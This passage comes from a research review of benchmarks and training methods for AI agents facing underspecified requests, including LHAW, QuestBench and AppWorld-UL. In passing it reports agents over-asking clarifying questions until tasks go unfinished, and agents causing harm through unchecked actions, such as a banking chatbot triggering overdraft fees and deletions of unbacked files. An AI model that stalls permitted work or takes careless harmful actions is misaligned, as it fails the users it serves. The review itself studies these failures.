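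In this example the agent might permanently end a subscription that the user would rather have paused. The formula counts every wrong call as equally bad, whether or not the user can undo it. It also treats all possible values as equally likely, although most people who write "cancel" probably want to end the subscription. Unless someone replaces these equal probabilities with real frequencies, a parameter with 50 possible values looks very uncertain even if nearly everyone chooses the same one.

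Suri and colleagues tested the agent on ClarifyBench, a set of tool tasks with a simulated user. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the agent got 59.7% of tool calls right on requests with missing or unclear parameters. The best alternative, which had the schema information in its prompt but did no calculation, got 55.7%. The difference in the number of questions was larger, with the agent averaging 1.39 per task and the alternative 2.56. But the agent still over-asked, averaging 1.08 questions per task when the request was already complete.

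The same certainty estimate can scale rewards during training. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models on about 9,000 examples from When2Call, a dataset in which a model must choose between asking a question, calling a tool, declining and answering directly. They multiplied the reward for a tool call by the certainty of the best call, and the reward for a question by one minus that certainty. At the start of the subscription example, a question would receive 5/6 of its reward and a call 1/6, and the reward for a question falls to zero once the user has specified everything.

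Accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 36.7% to 62.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Without the certainty weights, the larger model reached only 45.1%, which suggests that the weights caused much of the gain. However, these results are the best of three runs, and accuracy covers all four actions, so it does not separately measure how much the models improved at asking.

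### Working out which value matters

A schema lists the values a tool requires, but in a reasoning problem the model must work out for itself which unknown value matters. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, test this with problems in which one missing value is enough to find the answer. They describe each problem as a tuple ⟨X, D, C, A, y⟩:

- X is the set of variables, and D gives the values each can take.
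- C is the set of constraints that relate the variables.
- A is the set of values already known.
- y is the target, the quantity the user wants.

A problem is underspecified if its constraints (C) and the known variable values (A) do not together determine the target variable (y). A set of variables is sufficient if also knowing their values would determine y. In QuestBench's underspecified problems, the smallest sufficient set contains one variable, so one well-chosen question is enough to determine y.

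For example, a user says that Janet had some eggs and ate one, then asks how many she has now. The constraint is y = x₀ − x₁, where y is the number she has now, x₀ is the number she started with, and x₁ = 1 is the number she ate. The only useful question is how many eggs she had at first. Asking how many she ate would be over-asking, because the user already said. In this formulation, ambiguity arises when the model translates the words into equations and more than one translation fits, while missing information becomes a problem when the model tries to solve the equations.

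The models chose their questions from a list, which makes scoring exact but means they didn't have to write the questions themselves. Li, Kim and Wang ran the tests between June 2024 and March 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly on 98.0% of school maths problems written as equations and 91.3% of those written in words, but on only 49.9% of logic problems and 42.3% of planning problems. The maths problems had 3.5 variables on average and the logic problems had 38, so the logic problems had far more irrelevant unknowns to rule out.

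When the researchers kept only the logic problems that a model could solve with the missing fact restored, no model's accuracy at choosing questions rose by more than 1.1 percentage points, so weak reasoning does not explain the logic results. Evidently, a model that is good at using a fact can still be bad at noticing that it needs it, which gives some support for training on questions separately from training on solutions.

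Most real requests lack more than one piece of information. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang and colleagues extended QuestBench to problems with several missing values and tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The original maths problems had become too easy, even with several values hidden, so the researchers had to write harder ones. On logic problems that lacked two facts, the models underestimated the number of missing facts about four times as often as they overestimated it. They rarely mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one but often stopped asking too soon.

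The medical problems in the same study show that a question's relevance can depend on earlier answers. If a patient with arm pain says it is worst in the hand, the next question should be whether the fingers change colour in the cold; if the pain is worst in the forearm, it should be about redness. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate, even when they collected every necessary fact. A plain checklist cannot represent this dependence, so a task builder would have to record which answers make each item relevant.

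### Unstated goals

When a user leaves a goal unstated, the request has no empty field to show that something is missing. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, describe a bank customer who tells a chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the customer's current account, which triggers overdraft fees. It causes this harm by defaulting to exactly what the customer said. The customer could easily have explained, but assumed that the chatbot already knew.

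Sikes and Sreedharan studied this with 500 planning problems in which an agent must, for example, stack blocks, deliver packages or operate a planetary rover. Each problem's goal is a list of facts that should be true at the end, such as "block 5 is on block 1". The researchers removed one to five facts from the agent's copy of the list, then asked language models to name everything the user wanted. The shortened list was still a valid goal, so nothing in it showed that it was incomplete.

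The models had one clue, the plan the user expected the agent to follow. If the plan includes calibrating a camera for a particular target, the user probably wants a picture of it. No model asked a question unprompted, but the prompt called for an immediate answer, which may have discouraged questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write questions, had another language model answer them from the full goal list, and asked for the user's goals again. With the same wording of the final prompt, these were the largest gain and the largest loss:

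| Model and domain | Measure | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, stacking blocks | Problems fully correct | 13% | 42% |
| Gemma-4-26B, stacking blocks | Hidden goals found | 33% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-26B, stacking blocks | Answers with invented goals | 19% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, rovers | Problems fully correct | 52% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, rovers | Hidden goals found | 75% | 70% |
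| Qwen3.5-27B, rovers | Answers with invented goals | 5% | 34% |

Both models invented goals more often after asking questions. Gemma still gained because it found twice as many of the hidden goals. Qwen had already found most of them from the plan, so it had little to gain.

The simulated user contributed to the poor results. It sometimes listed every goal, which left the agent nothing to work out, and it often mixed false statements into correct answers, in one case claiming that the agent's goal list was complete. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of poor questions from that of poor answers. In training, the same fault would lower the reward for a good question, so a builder should check the simulator's answers against the hidden intent.

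### Grading what is missing

An older dataset, Intention-in-Interaction (IN3), rates the importance of each missing detail from 1 to 3. Qian, He and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Tell Me More!*. It has 1,369 tasks for agents, most of them vague. GPT-4 wrote the tasks and suggested what each one lacked, and human annotators revised the suggestions. Vague tasks in the training set have an average of 3.6 missing details. Each detail comes with a list of possible answers that the agent can offer the user.

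One IN3 task is "Locate the best yoga class in my city." The city is at level 3 because the agent can't search without it, while what the user means by "best" is at level 2 because it only improves the match. By the definitions above, the city is a missing parameter and the standard for "best" is a preference. IN3 doesn't label this difference, so its scores measure how well a model recovers important details but don't separate missing parameters from preferences.

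Importance levels are still useful for training, since a builder can give more reward for recovering the city than for recovering a taste in teachers. They also allow a better comparison of models than counting questions does. In a 2024 trial on ten tasks, annotators considered seven of Mistral 7B's eight questions necessary, and 16 of GPT-4's 24. Mistral asked fewer unnecessary questions but did not ask about most of the missing details.

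IN3 is less useful for measuring over-asking. Its test set has 95 vague tasks and 13 clear ones, so a model that labeled every task vague would be right 88% of the time. Researchers who use IN3 to test trained models need a separate set of clear requests.

### Unstated constraints

People often leave out constraints because they seem too obvious to mention. Someone who writes "Delete old documents to free up space" does not add "except files I'm still working on and anything without a backup". This example comes from *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), which tests agents on 205 scenarios set on a simulated iPhone. In another example, the user asks the agent to forward a project's email thread to a new vendor, but the thread contains internal comments about pricing.

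The scenarios fall into four categories: catastrophic risk, such as deleting the only copy of a file; privacy and security; accessibility; and a broader category for other expectations that depend on context. Some involve unstated goals as well as unstated constraints. In one, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each can listen to a podcast through one earbud. To do this well, the agent has to switch the phone to mono, so that both earbuds play the full sound, and centre the balance, which leans heavily to one side. The request mentions neither setting, but the agent can find both by checking the phone.

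The agents could not ask the user anything, so they had to discover each requirement on the phone. In these tests from early 2026, GPT-5.2-pro, the best of 16 models, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios and an average of 72.7% of the requirements per scenario. Neither figure estimates how often an agent would fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed.

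Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also examined 156 attempts in which an agent met some of the requirements and could have discovered the rest. The agent often acted without looking for relevant information, such as a calendar conflict.

A general question such as "Are there any restrictions?" would probably not have helped much, because the user in the document example has no list of restrictions in mind and may not know which files lack a backup. A better question uses something the agent has found, such as "Your thesis has no backup. Should I delete it anyway?" The user can answer that immediately. If no one is available to answer, a sensible default is to leave such files alone.

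This affects how a builder should write the reward for constraint episodes. Rewarding the model for asking as soon as it sees the request may teach it to ask the general question. A better design would put the relevant fact in the environment and reward the model for checking it, whether or not the model then asks. This is a suggestion, because *Implicit Intelligence* includes no training. The paper does propose measuring question-asking as a separate skill.

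### Preferences that users reveal indirectly

When an agent asks about a preference, the user may only hint at it. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with travel planning. The agent starts with the basics of the trip, such as the route and dates, but none of the user's preferences. If it asks about the right topic, the simulated user reveals a preference indirectly. For example, a user who wants a direct flight mentions a packed schedule. The benchmark has 82 preferences and 902 ways of hinting at them.

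If the conversation makes no progress for several turns, the simulated user volunteers a preference. Qian, Liu and colleagues count these separately from the ones the agent obtained by asking. In the main test, where an agent could recommend only one option for each part of the trip, Claude Sonnet 4 obtained the most preferences by asking, at 26.3%, and the user volunteered another 7.9%. Many questions were too vague or off topic. Depending on the model, only 11% to 34% of messages to the user addressed a preference the user had.

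An agent could uncover a preference without using it well. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered more preferences than GPT-4o, but its recommendations scored slightly lower (0.307 versus 0.329 out of 1).

A second version of the test let the agents recommend several options and counted only the best one. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.710, although the share of preferences it uncovered fell from 27.3% to 15.1%. It covered more possibilities without learning more about the user. A training reward based only on the final recommendation could teach a model to do the same, so episodes of this kind should limit the number of options or give separate credit for the preferences the model uncovers.

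### Preferences that depend on the options

A shopper can state a shoe size when asked, but may have no opinion on carbon-fibre plates until a shop assistant mentions them. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on both kinds of preference in online shopping and travel booking. It defines four preference dynamics, or ways a preference can emerge or change during a conversation. The scores below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested. A score of 1 means the agent satisfied every preference of that kind.

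| Dynamic | Example | What the agent must do | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecification | The user needs a certain shoe size | Ask | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Soft underspecification | The user would like non-GMO protein powder but could accept another | Ask, and report any difficulty to learn that the user is flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | The user wants strawberry flavour, which is unavailable, and would accept vanilla | Search, report the problem and agree on an alternative | 0.82 | 0.61 |
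| Triggered | The user discovers a wish for carbon-fibre plates | Mention the feature | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The scores for soft preferences are not directly comparable with the others, because an agent gets partial credit even when it fails to satisfy them. The low score for triggered preferences in shopping comes from only about 35 cases across 100 scenarios, but all five models scored only 0.09 to 0.23 on them under the standard prompt. In travel, triggered and unachievable preferences were about equally hard. A travel search has only about 14 options per booking, compared with more than a million products in the shop, so an agent is more likely to come across the relevant feature.

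Direct questions fail for different reasons with unachievable and triggered preferences. If a preference is unachievable, the user can answer truthfully, but no product fits. The simulator reveals the alternative only after the agent has searched and reported the problem. With a triggered preference, the user has nothing to report until the agent mentions the specific feature, and the simulator deflects general questions such as "Is there anything else you'd like?" The agent therefore has to look through the products before it can say anything useful.

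The researchers also tried a prompt that made the agents state, before each action, whether they were unsure about a preference. This changed overall task scores by less than 0.03 for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that its completion rate in travel fell from 95.7% to 22.5%. Asking agents whether they are unsure is a poor way to find triggered preferences, because an agent that has never seen a carbon-fibre plate among the products has no reason to report uncertainty about one.

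The builder of a training episode must store each triggered preference in the hidden intent along with its trigger, because the simulated user should behave as if the preference did not exist until the agent mentions the relevant feature. A reward for asking questions would give nothing to an agent that says "This pair has a carbon-fibre plate, which makes the sole stiffer", because that is not a question. The simpler reward used by Pranav M R and colleagues, which scores only the final result, would give the agent credit if it then bought the right shoes.

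## How is a category turned into a training task?

A builder turns a category into training tasks by editing complete requests so that they leave one kind of detail unspecified. Pu and colleagues describe this process step by step for LHAW, which they built to test agents rather than to train them. LHAW still produces most of what a training episode needs: an unclear request, a hidden intent, a checklist and a user simulator. Its tasks come from three existing benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, SWE-Bench Pro consists of problems in real code, and MCP-Atlas tests agents on a wide range of tools.

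### LHAW's four categories

Pu and colleagues based their taxonomy on agent failures rather than linguistic theory. They analysed 33 tasks from TheAgentCompany and identified the kinds of missing information that made agents fail or produce inconsistent results. They grouped these into four categories, or dimensions, each with several subdimensions.

| Dimension | What the agent doesn't know | Subdimensions | Example |
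|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | Target, format, content, acceptance criteria | "Write the summary", with no audience or length |
| Constraint | The rules and limits for doing it | Numeric limit, precision, time range, selection rule, method | "List top customers", with no measure of "top" |
| Input | Which data or system to use, and where it is | Source, location, identifier, version | "Use the latest dataset", with no location |
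| Context | The background needed to understand the request | Terminology, business rules, conventions, knowledge of tools | "Send the report to the team", with no team named |

In LHAW, a constraint can be a budget, a sorting rule or a number of decimal places. Missing parameters can fall into different dimensions. For example, an order number is an input and a price limit is a constraint. The taxonomy leaves out preferences, possibly because the source benchmarks score tasks with fixed checks, which can't measure whether a user would prefer one correct result to another.

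### Choosing what to remove

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads the complete task and lists its segments, the pieces of information that can be removed separately. For each segment, it copies the exact wording from the task, extracts the value (such as a filename, a number or a rule) and assigns a dimension and subdimension. Pu and colleagues can also give it a record of an agent completing the task and the task's checkpoints, the intermediate results that the benchmark scores. In that case, the model also notes whether the agent used the segment and which checkpoints depend on it.

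The model also gives each segment two scores, both of which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality measures the harm if the agent used the wrong value: 1 means the task would fail, 0.5 that the result would be worse, and 0 that the difference would be cosmetic. Guessability measures whether the agent could recover the value without being told: 0 means it could not, 0.5 that it might find the value by looking around, and 1 that the value is obvious. The two scores give a priority:

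priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

In one task from TheAgentCompany, the agent must calculate each employee's pay from "april-attendance-data.csv" and a list of salary rates, then save the result as "april-payroll.xlsx". Using the wrong attendance file would ruin the payroll, so its criticality is 1. The agent could probably find the right file by listing the folder, so guessability is 0.5 and the priority is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The name of the output file also has a criticality of 1, because the benchmark checks for that name. Nothing in the folder reveals it, so guessability is 0 and the priority is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. A detail with an obvious default has a guessability of 1, so its priority is 0 however critical it is.

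The instructions to the model illustrate the guessability scores with these same two kinds of detail, output filenames and input files. Following these instructions will tend to rank goals above inputs, which may help explain why goals are the most common dimension in the finished benchmark. Pu and colleagues also aimed for a variety of dimensions when they chose the final tasks, so the formula was not the only influence on the mix.

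### Three ways to remove a detail

The pipeline can remove a segment in three ways. "Delete" takes it out entirely, while "vaguify" replaces it with vague language such as "the file" and "genericize" with a generic phrase such as "appropriate format". Pu and colleagues show all three on a spreadsheet formatting task that originally specifies the colour of the header cells and the alignment of the values.

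| Version | Colour of the header cells | Alignment of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "skyblue (#87CEEB)" | "horizontally centered in their cells" |
| Delete | No colour given | "in their cells" |
| Vaguify | "a specific shade of blue" | "centered in their cells" |
| Genericize | "an appropriate color" | "suitably aligned in their cells" |

In the deleted version, the agent still has to change the header colour, so it can tell that a value is missing. But the second instruction is now to make sure that the values are in their cells, which they always are, and nothing suggests that the user cares about alignment. In the vaguified version, "a specific shade of blue" gives the agent an obvious question to ask, while "centered" could now mean horizontally or vertically. "An appropriate color" seems to leave the choice to the agent, so the user would have little reason to object to a grey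 header.

The same two details can therefore produce a missing parameter, an ambiguity or an apparent free choice, depending on the edit. Pu and colleagues label both details as constraints in every version because their labels describe the removed detail, not the resulting request. A training set balanced by these labels could still have very uneven shares of ambiguity and missing information.

The choice of edit also affects difficulty, as agents failed most often on vaguified requests. The published benchmark uses only deletion, however.

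### Trial runs

An edit can fail to make a request unclear in any way that matters, or it can turn the request into a different task. Pu and colleagues check for both problems by running agents on each edited version. They first select tasks that agents can largely do when the request is complete, so that a later failure probably comes from the edit. This left 13 of the 33 tasks from TheAgentCompany. The selection would also help in training, because a model learns nothing from tasks it always fails.

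Each attempt ends in a terminal state, the list of checkpoints the agent passed and failed. Pu and colleagues sort the edited versions by the number of successful attempts and the number of different terminal states. Suppose the payroll task has two checkpoints, one for creating the file and one for the correct totals, and write 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Three attempts could then turn out as follows:

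| Class | Condition | Example of three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | No attempt succeeds | (1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) |
| Divergent | Some succeed, and the terminal states differ | (1, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) |
| Benign | All succeed with the same terminal state | (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, 1) |
| New task | None succeeds, all end in the same state, and a judge finds that they completed the edited request | (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) |

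The last class, new tasks, covers edits such as dropping the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34. Every agent returns the full list of users, which is correct for the edited request but wrong for the original. A language model judges the edited versions, and Pu and colleagues discard those it identifies as new tasks.

Deleting segments from the 13 tasks gave 233 versions, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. Pu and colleagues wanted 30% of the final selection to be benign, but deletion had produced too few harmless gaps, so the 15 benign versions made up only 18% of the 85 tasks they kept from this source.

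These classes could guide a training reward. The model would earn credit for asking a question on an outcome-critical version, while a question on a benign one would count as over-asking. But the classes depend on the agents used in the trials, since a better agent may find information that a weaker one misses. A builder would therefore have to repeat the trials with the model in training, and perhaps again as it improved. Each repeat would take about 700 runs of long tasks, with three attempts at each of the 233 versions.

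The filter for new tasks makes sense in a benchmark, because an agent should not fail for doing exactly what the request says. But a training set filtered this way would contain few requests whose wording gives no hint that a constraint is missing. Someone who asks for all users but needs only young adults has left a constraint unstated, just like someone who forgets to mention a budget. The unstated goals in Sikes and Sreedharan's planning problems could not be detected from the request either.

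Pu and colleagues name post-training, the further training of an existing language model, as a future use of LHAW. Their simulator and checklist would carry over directly, and the reward could be the share of removed segments that the agent recovers. They exclude requests with several valid readings, which they call semantic ambiguity, but a few may still get in. For example, "Send the report to the team" has two readings if the sender belongs to two teams.

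### Generating unclear programming problems

In *ClarifyCoder*, Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025) use categories to generate training data directly. They had Google's Gemini model rewrite each problem in APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems, as ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent, with separate instructions for each category. Gemini made a problem ambiguous by creating several valid interpretations or leaving key details open, incomplete by omitting something essential, and inconsistent by adding conflicting statements. The resulting 29,896 examples are balanced by design, with about 10,000 per category.

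The researchers define the categories in terms of the programs that would satisfy a problem. Let R be the stated requirements, H the set of programs that meet them, and H* the set of programs the user would accept.

- A problem is ambiguous if H* is smaller than H, so that some program meets every stated requirement but is not what the user wants.
- It is incomplete if adding some missing requirement r to R would narrow H down to H*.
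- It is inconsistent if H is empty, because no program can meet all the requirements.

By these definitions, every incomplete problem is also ambiguous. One of the paper's examples of ambiguity is a function that should "return list with elements incremented by a number". This description has only one reading but omits the number, so it is a case of missing information. In the inconsistent version, the description says to add 1 but the example turns [1, 2, 3] into [3, 4, 5]. That problem also needs a clarifying question, even though the user has said too much.

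Gemini also writes the clarifying questions. It is given both the original and the edited problem so that it can identify what is missing, but it is instructed to write as if it had seen only the edited one. Otherwise, the question could mention a detail that the trained model has no access to. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which removes information from software bug reports, instead filters out such questions afterwards.

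The examples end with the question, so no simulated user answers it and the model gets no reward for using the answer. Wu and colleagues mixed these examples with ordinary programming problems and fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model. They then tested it on a separate set of unclear problems and counted how often it asked a question.

| Category | Asked before training | Asked after training |
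|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 51.2% | 76.2% |
| Ambiguous | 15.2% | 62.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1.8% | 48.8% |

The gap between the highest and lowest rates of asking shrank from 49 to 27 percentage points, but the order stayed the same. The three categories had equal shares in training, and the researchers did not try other shares, so these results can't show how much the balance contributed.

The trained model asked more questions but, after receiving answers, solved 29.4% of the unclear programming problems, compared with 42.0% for the original model. This is probably because it had practised asking questions but not using the answers. Its success rate on clear problems barely changed (73.6% before training, 74.9% after), so it can't have responded to many of them with questions instead of solutions.

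Wu and colleagues also tested whether their edits had made the problems ambiguous. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict, and found an average of 26.1 for the edited problems and 17.6 for the clarifying questions. This is weak evidence of ambiguity, because problem descriptions may be harder to predict than questions even without edits. A comparison with the original problems would have been more informative.

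### Making the whole request vague

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, generate vague requests without using categories. Their training environment, UserVille, includes a step called prompt vaguenization, in which a language model rewrites a precise request to keep at most one key detail, in generalised form. This shortens requests to fix software from an average of 193.8 words to 11.4, and research questions from 97.1 to 17.8.

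One research question describes a child who went missing several times between 2014 and 2018, then asks what colour shirt the child was last wearing in 2018. The vague version asks only what colour shirt "they" were last seen wearing when they went missing in 2018. It leaves out the child's identity and every clue for finding it. The pronoun may make this look like referential ambiguity, but the conversation contains no candidates for "they" to refer to.

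Because so much is removed at once, the mix of missing details depends on what the original requests contained. Researchers also have no labels for later separating missing error messages from, say, missing software versions.

The full request still provides a test of the agent's questions. A question is "low-effort" if the simulated user can answer it from the full request, "medium-effort" if the user has to say "I don't know", and "high-effort" if answering it would take extra work, such as reading the code. On top of the reward for completing the task, the agent earns 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort. It loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. A further reward depends on whether the agent follows the user's preferences about the interaction, such as receiving only one question at a time.

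In a preliminary comparison, an agent trained without these bonuses and penalties asked an average of 4.65 questions, 51% of which were good. An agent trained with both asked an average of 1.10, and 93% were good. The main training used Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model, and included 12 vague requests for every precise one. After training, the model asked at least one question on 100% of vague software requests, up from 50%, and on 85% of vague research requests, up from 51%. It still rarely asked questions when the request was precise.

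The researchers conclude that the model learned to recognise ambiguity, but their vague and precise requests differ so much in length that a model could tell them apart by that alone. A stronger test would use long requests with one important gap and short requests that are complete.

### Hiding a chosen number of details

The method of Pranav M R and colleagues gives the builder more control over how much information is missing, again without categories. A language model first splits a detailed description of a photograph into separate facts. Each fact gets an importance weight between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no question to check whether the final description contains it. The researchers kept only the 479 of 2,000 descriptions that had at least 20 facts.

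For each description, they draw a number k uniformly from 1 to 15 and hide k facts. The number varies so that the model can't rely on asking a fixed number of questions. They pick the facts to hide one by one, with probability proportional to each fact's weight. A second language model then turns the remaining facts into a natural request of one to three sentences.

One such request describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. It leaves out eight facts, including these:

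| Hidden fact | Weight | Question for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| The sign shows a black horse and buggy | 0.9 | Does the sign feature a black horse and buggy? |
| The background is a blue sky | 0.7 | Is the background a blue sky? |
| There is a tree in the scene | 0.5 | Is a tree present in the scene? |

On each draw, the horse and buggy is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely to be picked as the tree. Unlike LHAW's priority score, these weights ignore how easily a fact can be guessed. The request says the photograph was taken in daytime, so an assistant might well guess the blue sky without asking, and LHAW's formula would have lowered the sky's priority for that reason. Pranav M R and colleagues deal with guessing during training instead. The advantage is relative to the group, so a fact that the model guesses in every attempt doesn't raise one attempt's advantage above another's.

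The hidden facts all describe the objects the picture should contain, their colours and their positions. Training on them gave the model practice at asking about appearance but not at choosing between two readings of a sentence. The model also didn't practise deciding when to stop, because each training episode allowed exactly k questions. When it could stop on its own, it asked an average of 1.86 fewer questions than there were hidden facts.

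### Changing the environment

A builder can also leave the request unchanged and alter the environment. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) has agents work in simulated versions of everyday apps such as Amazon, Spotify and Gmail. It describes each task as a tuple (I, S₀, E, K), where I is the instruction, S₀ the starting state of the apps, E the tests for whether the agent succeeded, and K the information only the user has. In an ordinary task, K is empty. To make interaction necessary, the researchers change I, S₀ or E and put the missing information in K as question-answer pairs.

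Their underspecified tasks include both kinds of edit. In one task, the user wants to order kites and sleeping pads that will arrive before a trip begins. The researchers deleted the date of the trip, so the agent has to ask for it. In another, the user wants to follow musicians that friends and coworkers recommended by first name. The researchers changed one recommendation to "Lucas", and the simulated Spotify has two artists called Lucas. The instruction looks the same as before, and the agent can discover the ambiguity only by searching for the name.

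The benchmark has two other categories, infeasible tasks and tasks that require confirmation. An infeasible task might ask the agent to forward an email to an address that doesn't exist, when the user has the right one. A confirmation task might tell the agent to check with the user if a payment doesn't match the price of an order. The original request isn't unclear in the way it was with the two artists, but the agent still has to speak to the user at the right moment. The three categories and their combinations make up 516 tasks.

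Each task comes with a program that solves it using the stored answers, which proves that the task is possible. Chen and colleagues also checked whether agents needed the answers. An agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 83.3% of the underspecified tasks when its instructions included all the answers, and 24.5% when the user refused to answer anything. In the normal setting, where it had to ask, it completed 38.2% and asked every necessary question in those runs. Some success without answers is expected, because an agent that has to choose between two notes or two artists will sometimes guess correctly.

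The agent based on Claude Opus 4.7, the best in the test, asked 61.8% of the necessary questions on underspecified tasks and 81.4% on infeasible ones. Infeasible tasks may be easier to notice because something usually goes wrong, such as an error when the agent sends the email, whereas following the wrong Lucas causes no error.

AppWorld-UL is a benchmark, and its method would be labor-intensive for training because the researchers designed each change by hand, which took about six hours. Changing the environment can take much less work if the data already lists the possible referents. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) generates training episodes from SIMMC 2.1, a set of shopping dialogues with labels for every item that an ambiguous expression could refer to. For example, if a customer asks about "the grey jacket" when five are in view, the method keeps the sentence, reduces the candidates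 to, say, three, and chooses one as the jacket the customer means. It adds no new text, and it discards episodes in which the sentence no longer fits the smaller set.

This method also lets the researchers control how many questions an episode needs. They had 7,405 real episodes that needed no question, so they generated new ones until they had as many for each of one, two and three questions. The resulting dataset is balanced by number of questions but not by category, because every unclear episode involves an ambiguous reference. They used the generated episodes only for supervised fine-tuning and used only real ones for reinforcement learning.

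### How the edit determines the category mix

These methods suggest that the choice of edit largely determines which categories a training set can contain. In the restaurant booking, deleting "at no more than €40 a head" leaves the request missing a constraint regardless of context, but deleting "design" from "the design team" makes it ambiguous only because the sender belongs to two teams.

No deletion from that request could create a scope ambiguity, because it asks for one table for one team. The builder would need a request such as "Book every team a table at a restaurant near the office, the same one for all of them." Deleting the last phrase makes it unclear whether each team may go to a different restaurant. Task descriptions rarely include a phrase whose only purpose is to settle scope, and none of LHAW's 17 subdimensions covers such phrases. A pipeline that only deletes will therefore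 produce many tasks with missing information and almost none with scope ambiguity, even if its taxonomy lists both.

| Edit | What it produces easily | What it rarely produces |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a detail | Missing parameters and constraints | Scope and attachment ambiguity |
| Replace a detail with a looser phrase | Vague terms and some ambiguity | Gaps that leave no trace in the request |
| Add a conflicting statement | Contradictions | Missing information |
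| Add a second candidate to the environment | Referential ambiguity | Scope ambiguity |
| Write a sentence to fit two chosen readings | Lexical, scope and attachment ambiguity | Unstated goals and preferences |

This table is an inference from the methods and their examples, because none of these studies compares edits by the categories they produce. The categories also depend on the source texts, since a builder can delete only what the original request contains. For example, LHAW's tasks from TheAgentCompany include no gaps in context.

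Edits also differ in how much checking they need. After deleting a detail, a builder mainly has to check that the agent can't find it elsewhere. Generated ambiguities can fail in less obvious ways. In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), a language model wrote follow-up questions that were meant to have an unclear referent, but the earlier conversation often made the referent clear, so the researchers had to review the questions by hand.

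Deletion is thus the easiest edit to apply and check, which gives builders a reason to rely on it. Doing so would emphasize missing information, which may suit assistants that use tools, since missing values were the most common flaw in the instructions that Wang and colleagues collected. It would suit an assistant for database queries less well, because its training would include almost no questions with ambiguous scope or attachment, like those in AMBROSIA.

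## Do people and models sort requests into the same categories?

Category labels are reliable only if different people, or a person and a model, would give the same gap the same label. Wrong labels distort the category mix and any scores broken down by category, but they don't affect the reward for an episode, because the checklist stores the missing detail itself. If the user's limit is €40 a head, a question about the budget earns credit whether the builder labels the limit a constraint or a preference.

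### One request under four schemes

CLAMBER and LHAW already differ in how they sort requests, and two other schemes differ again. Tang, Soulier and Guigue (2025), in *Clarifying Ambiguities*, use three labels that each correspond to something an assistant can do. "Semantic" means working out which meaning the user intends, "specify" means narrowing a broad query, and "generalize" means checking whether the user wants something broader than the query. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, base four types on linguistic theory:

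- Missing necessary components: "What's the capital?" doesn't name a country.
- Undetermined words or references: "the Giants" could be a football team or a baseball team.
- Undetermined perspective or granularity: the First World War could have "broken out" in a political or a military sense.
- Undetermined standard or preference: "the best smartwatches" leaves open what counts as best.

None of these papers classifies the restaurant request, "Book a table for the team on Friday", so the table below applies their definitions to it.

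| Withheld item | CLAMBER | LHAW | Four linguistic types | Three actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Semantic | Context | Word or reference | Semantic |
| Date | When | Constraint | Word or reference | Specify |
| Party size | What | Constraint | Missing component | Specify |
| Budget | What | Constraint | Standard or preference | Specify |
| Diet | Whom | Constraint | Standard or preference | Specify |

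LHAW classifies four of the five gaps as constraints, while CLAMBER puts no more than two in any one category. A training set of such requests would look concentrated in one category under LHAW but fairly varied under CLAMBER.

The date could also be classed as either ambiguity or missing information. "Friday" could refer to either of two days, which makes it an undetermined reference. But CLAMBER has a category for missing times, and Tang, Soulier and Guigue put queries that depend on time under "specify".

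The budget is the hardest item to classify. The fourth linguistic type applies only when a request contains an expression with an open standard, such as "best" or "cheap", and the restaurant request contains none. *Who won the last elections?* (Huang, 2025), the thesis that introduced the four types, counts a query as fully specified if none of them applies, so on a strict reading a request that left out only the budget would count as complete. The scheme was designed for questions about facts and has no obvious place for a constraint that the wording doesn't indicate.

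"Generalize" doesn't appear in the table, but it would apply if the sender wanted ideas for a team evening and had thought only of dinner. Tang, Soulier and Guigue give the example of someone who searches for "mirror effect in small room" but may want general advice on interior design. The other three schemes have no category for a request that is too narrow.

### Why one request can carry several labels

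Some requests are ambiguous in more than one way. Huang gives "Locate the nearest yoga class with the best reviews in my city" two labels, one because the city is unnamed and one because the standards for "nearest" and "best reviews" are left open. Such overlap is common in AmbigQA, a 2020 collection of Google search questions that annotators paired with every answer they could find in Wikipedia. Its creators sorted 100 sampled questions into six types, and the shares add up to 121% because some questions belong to more than one type.

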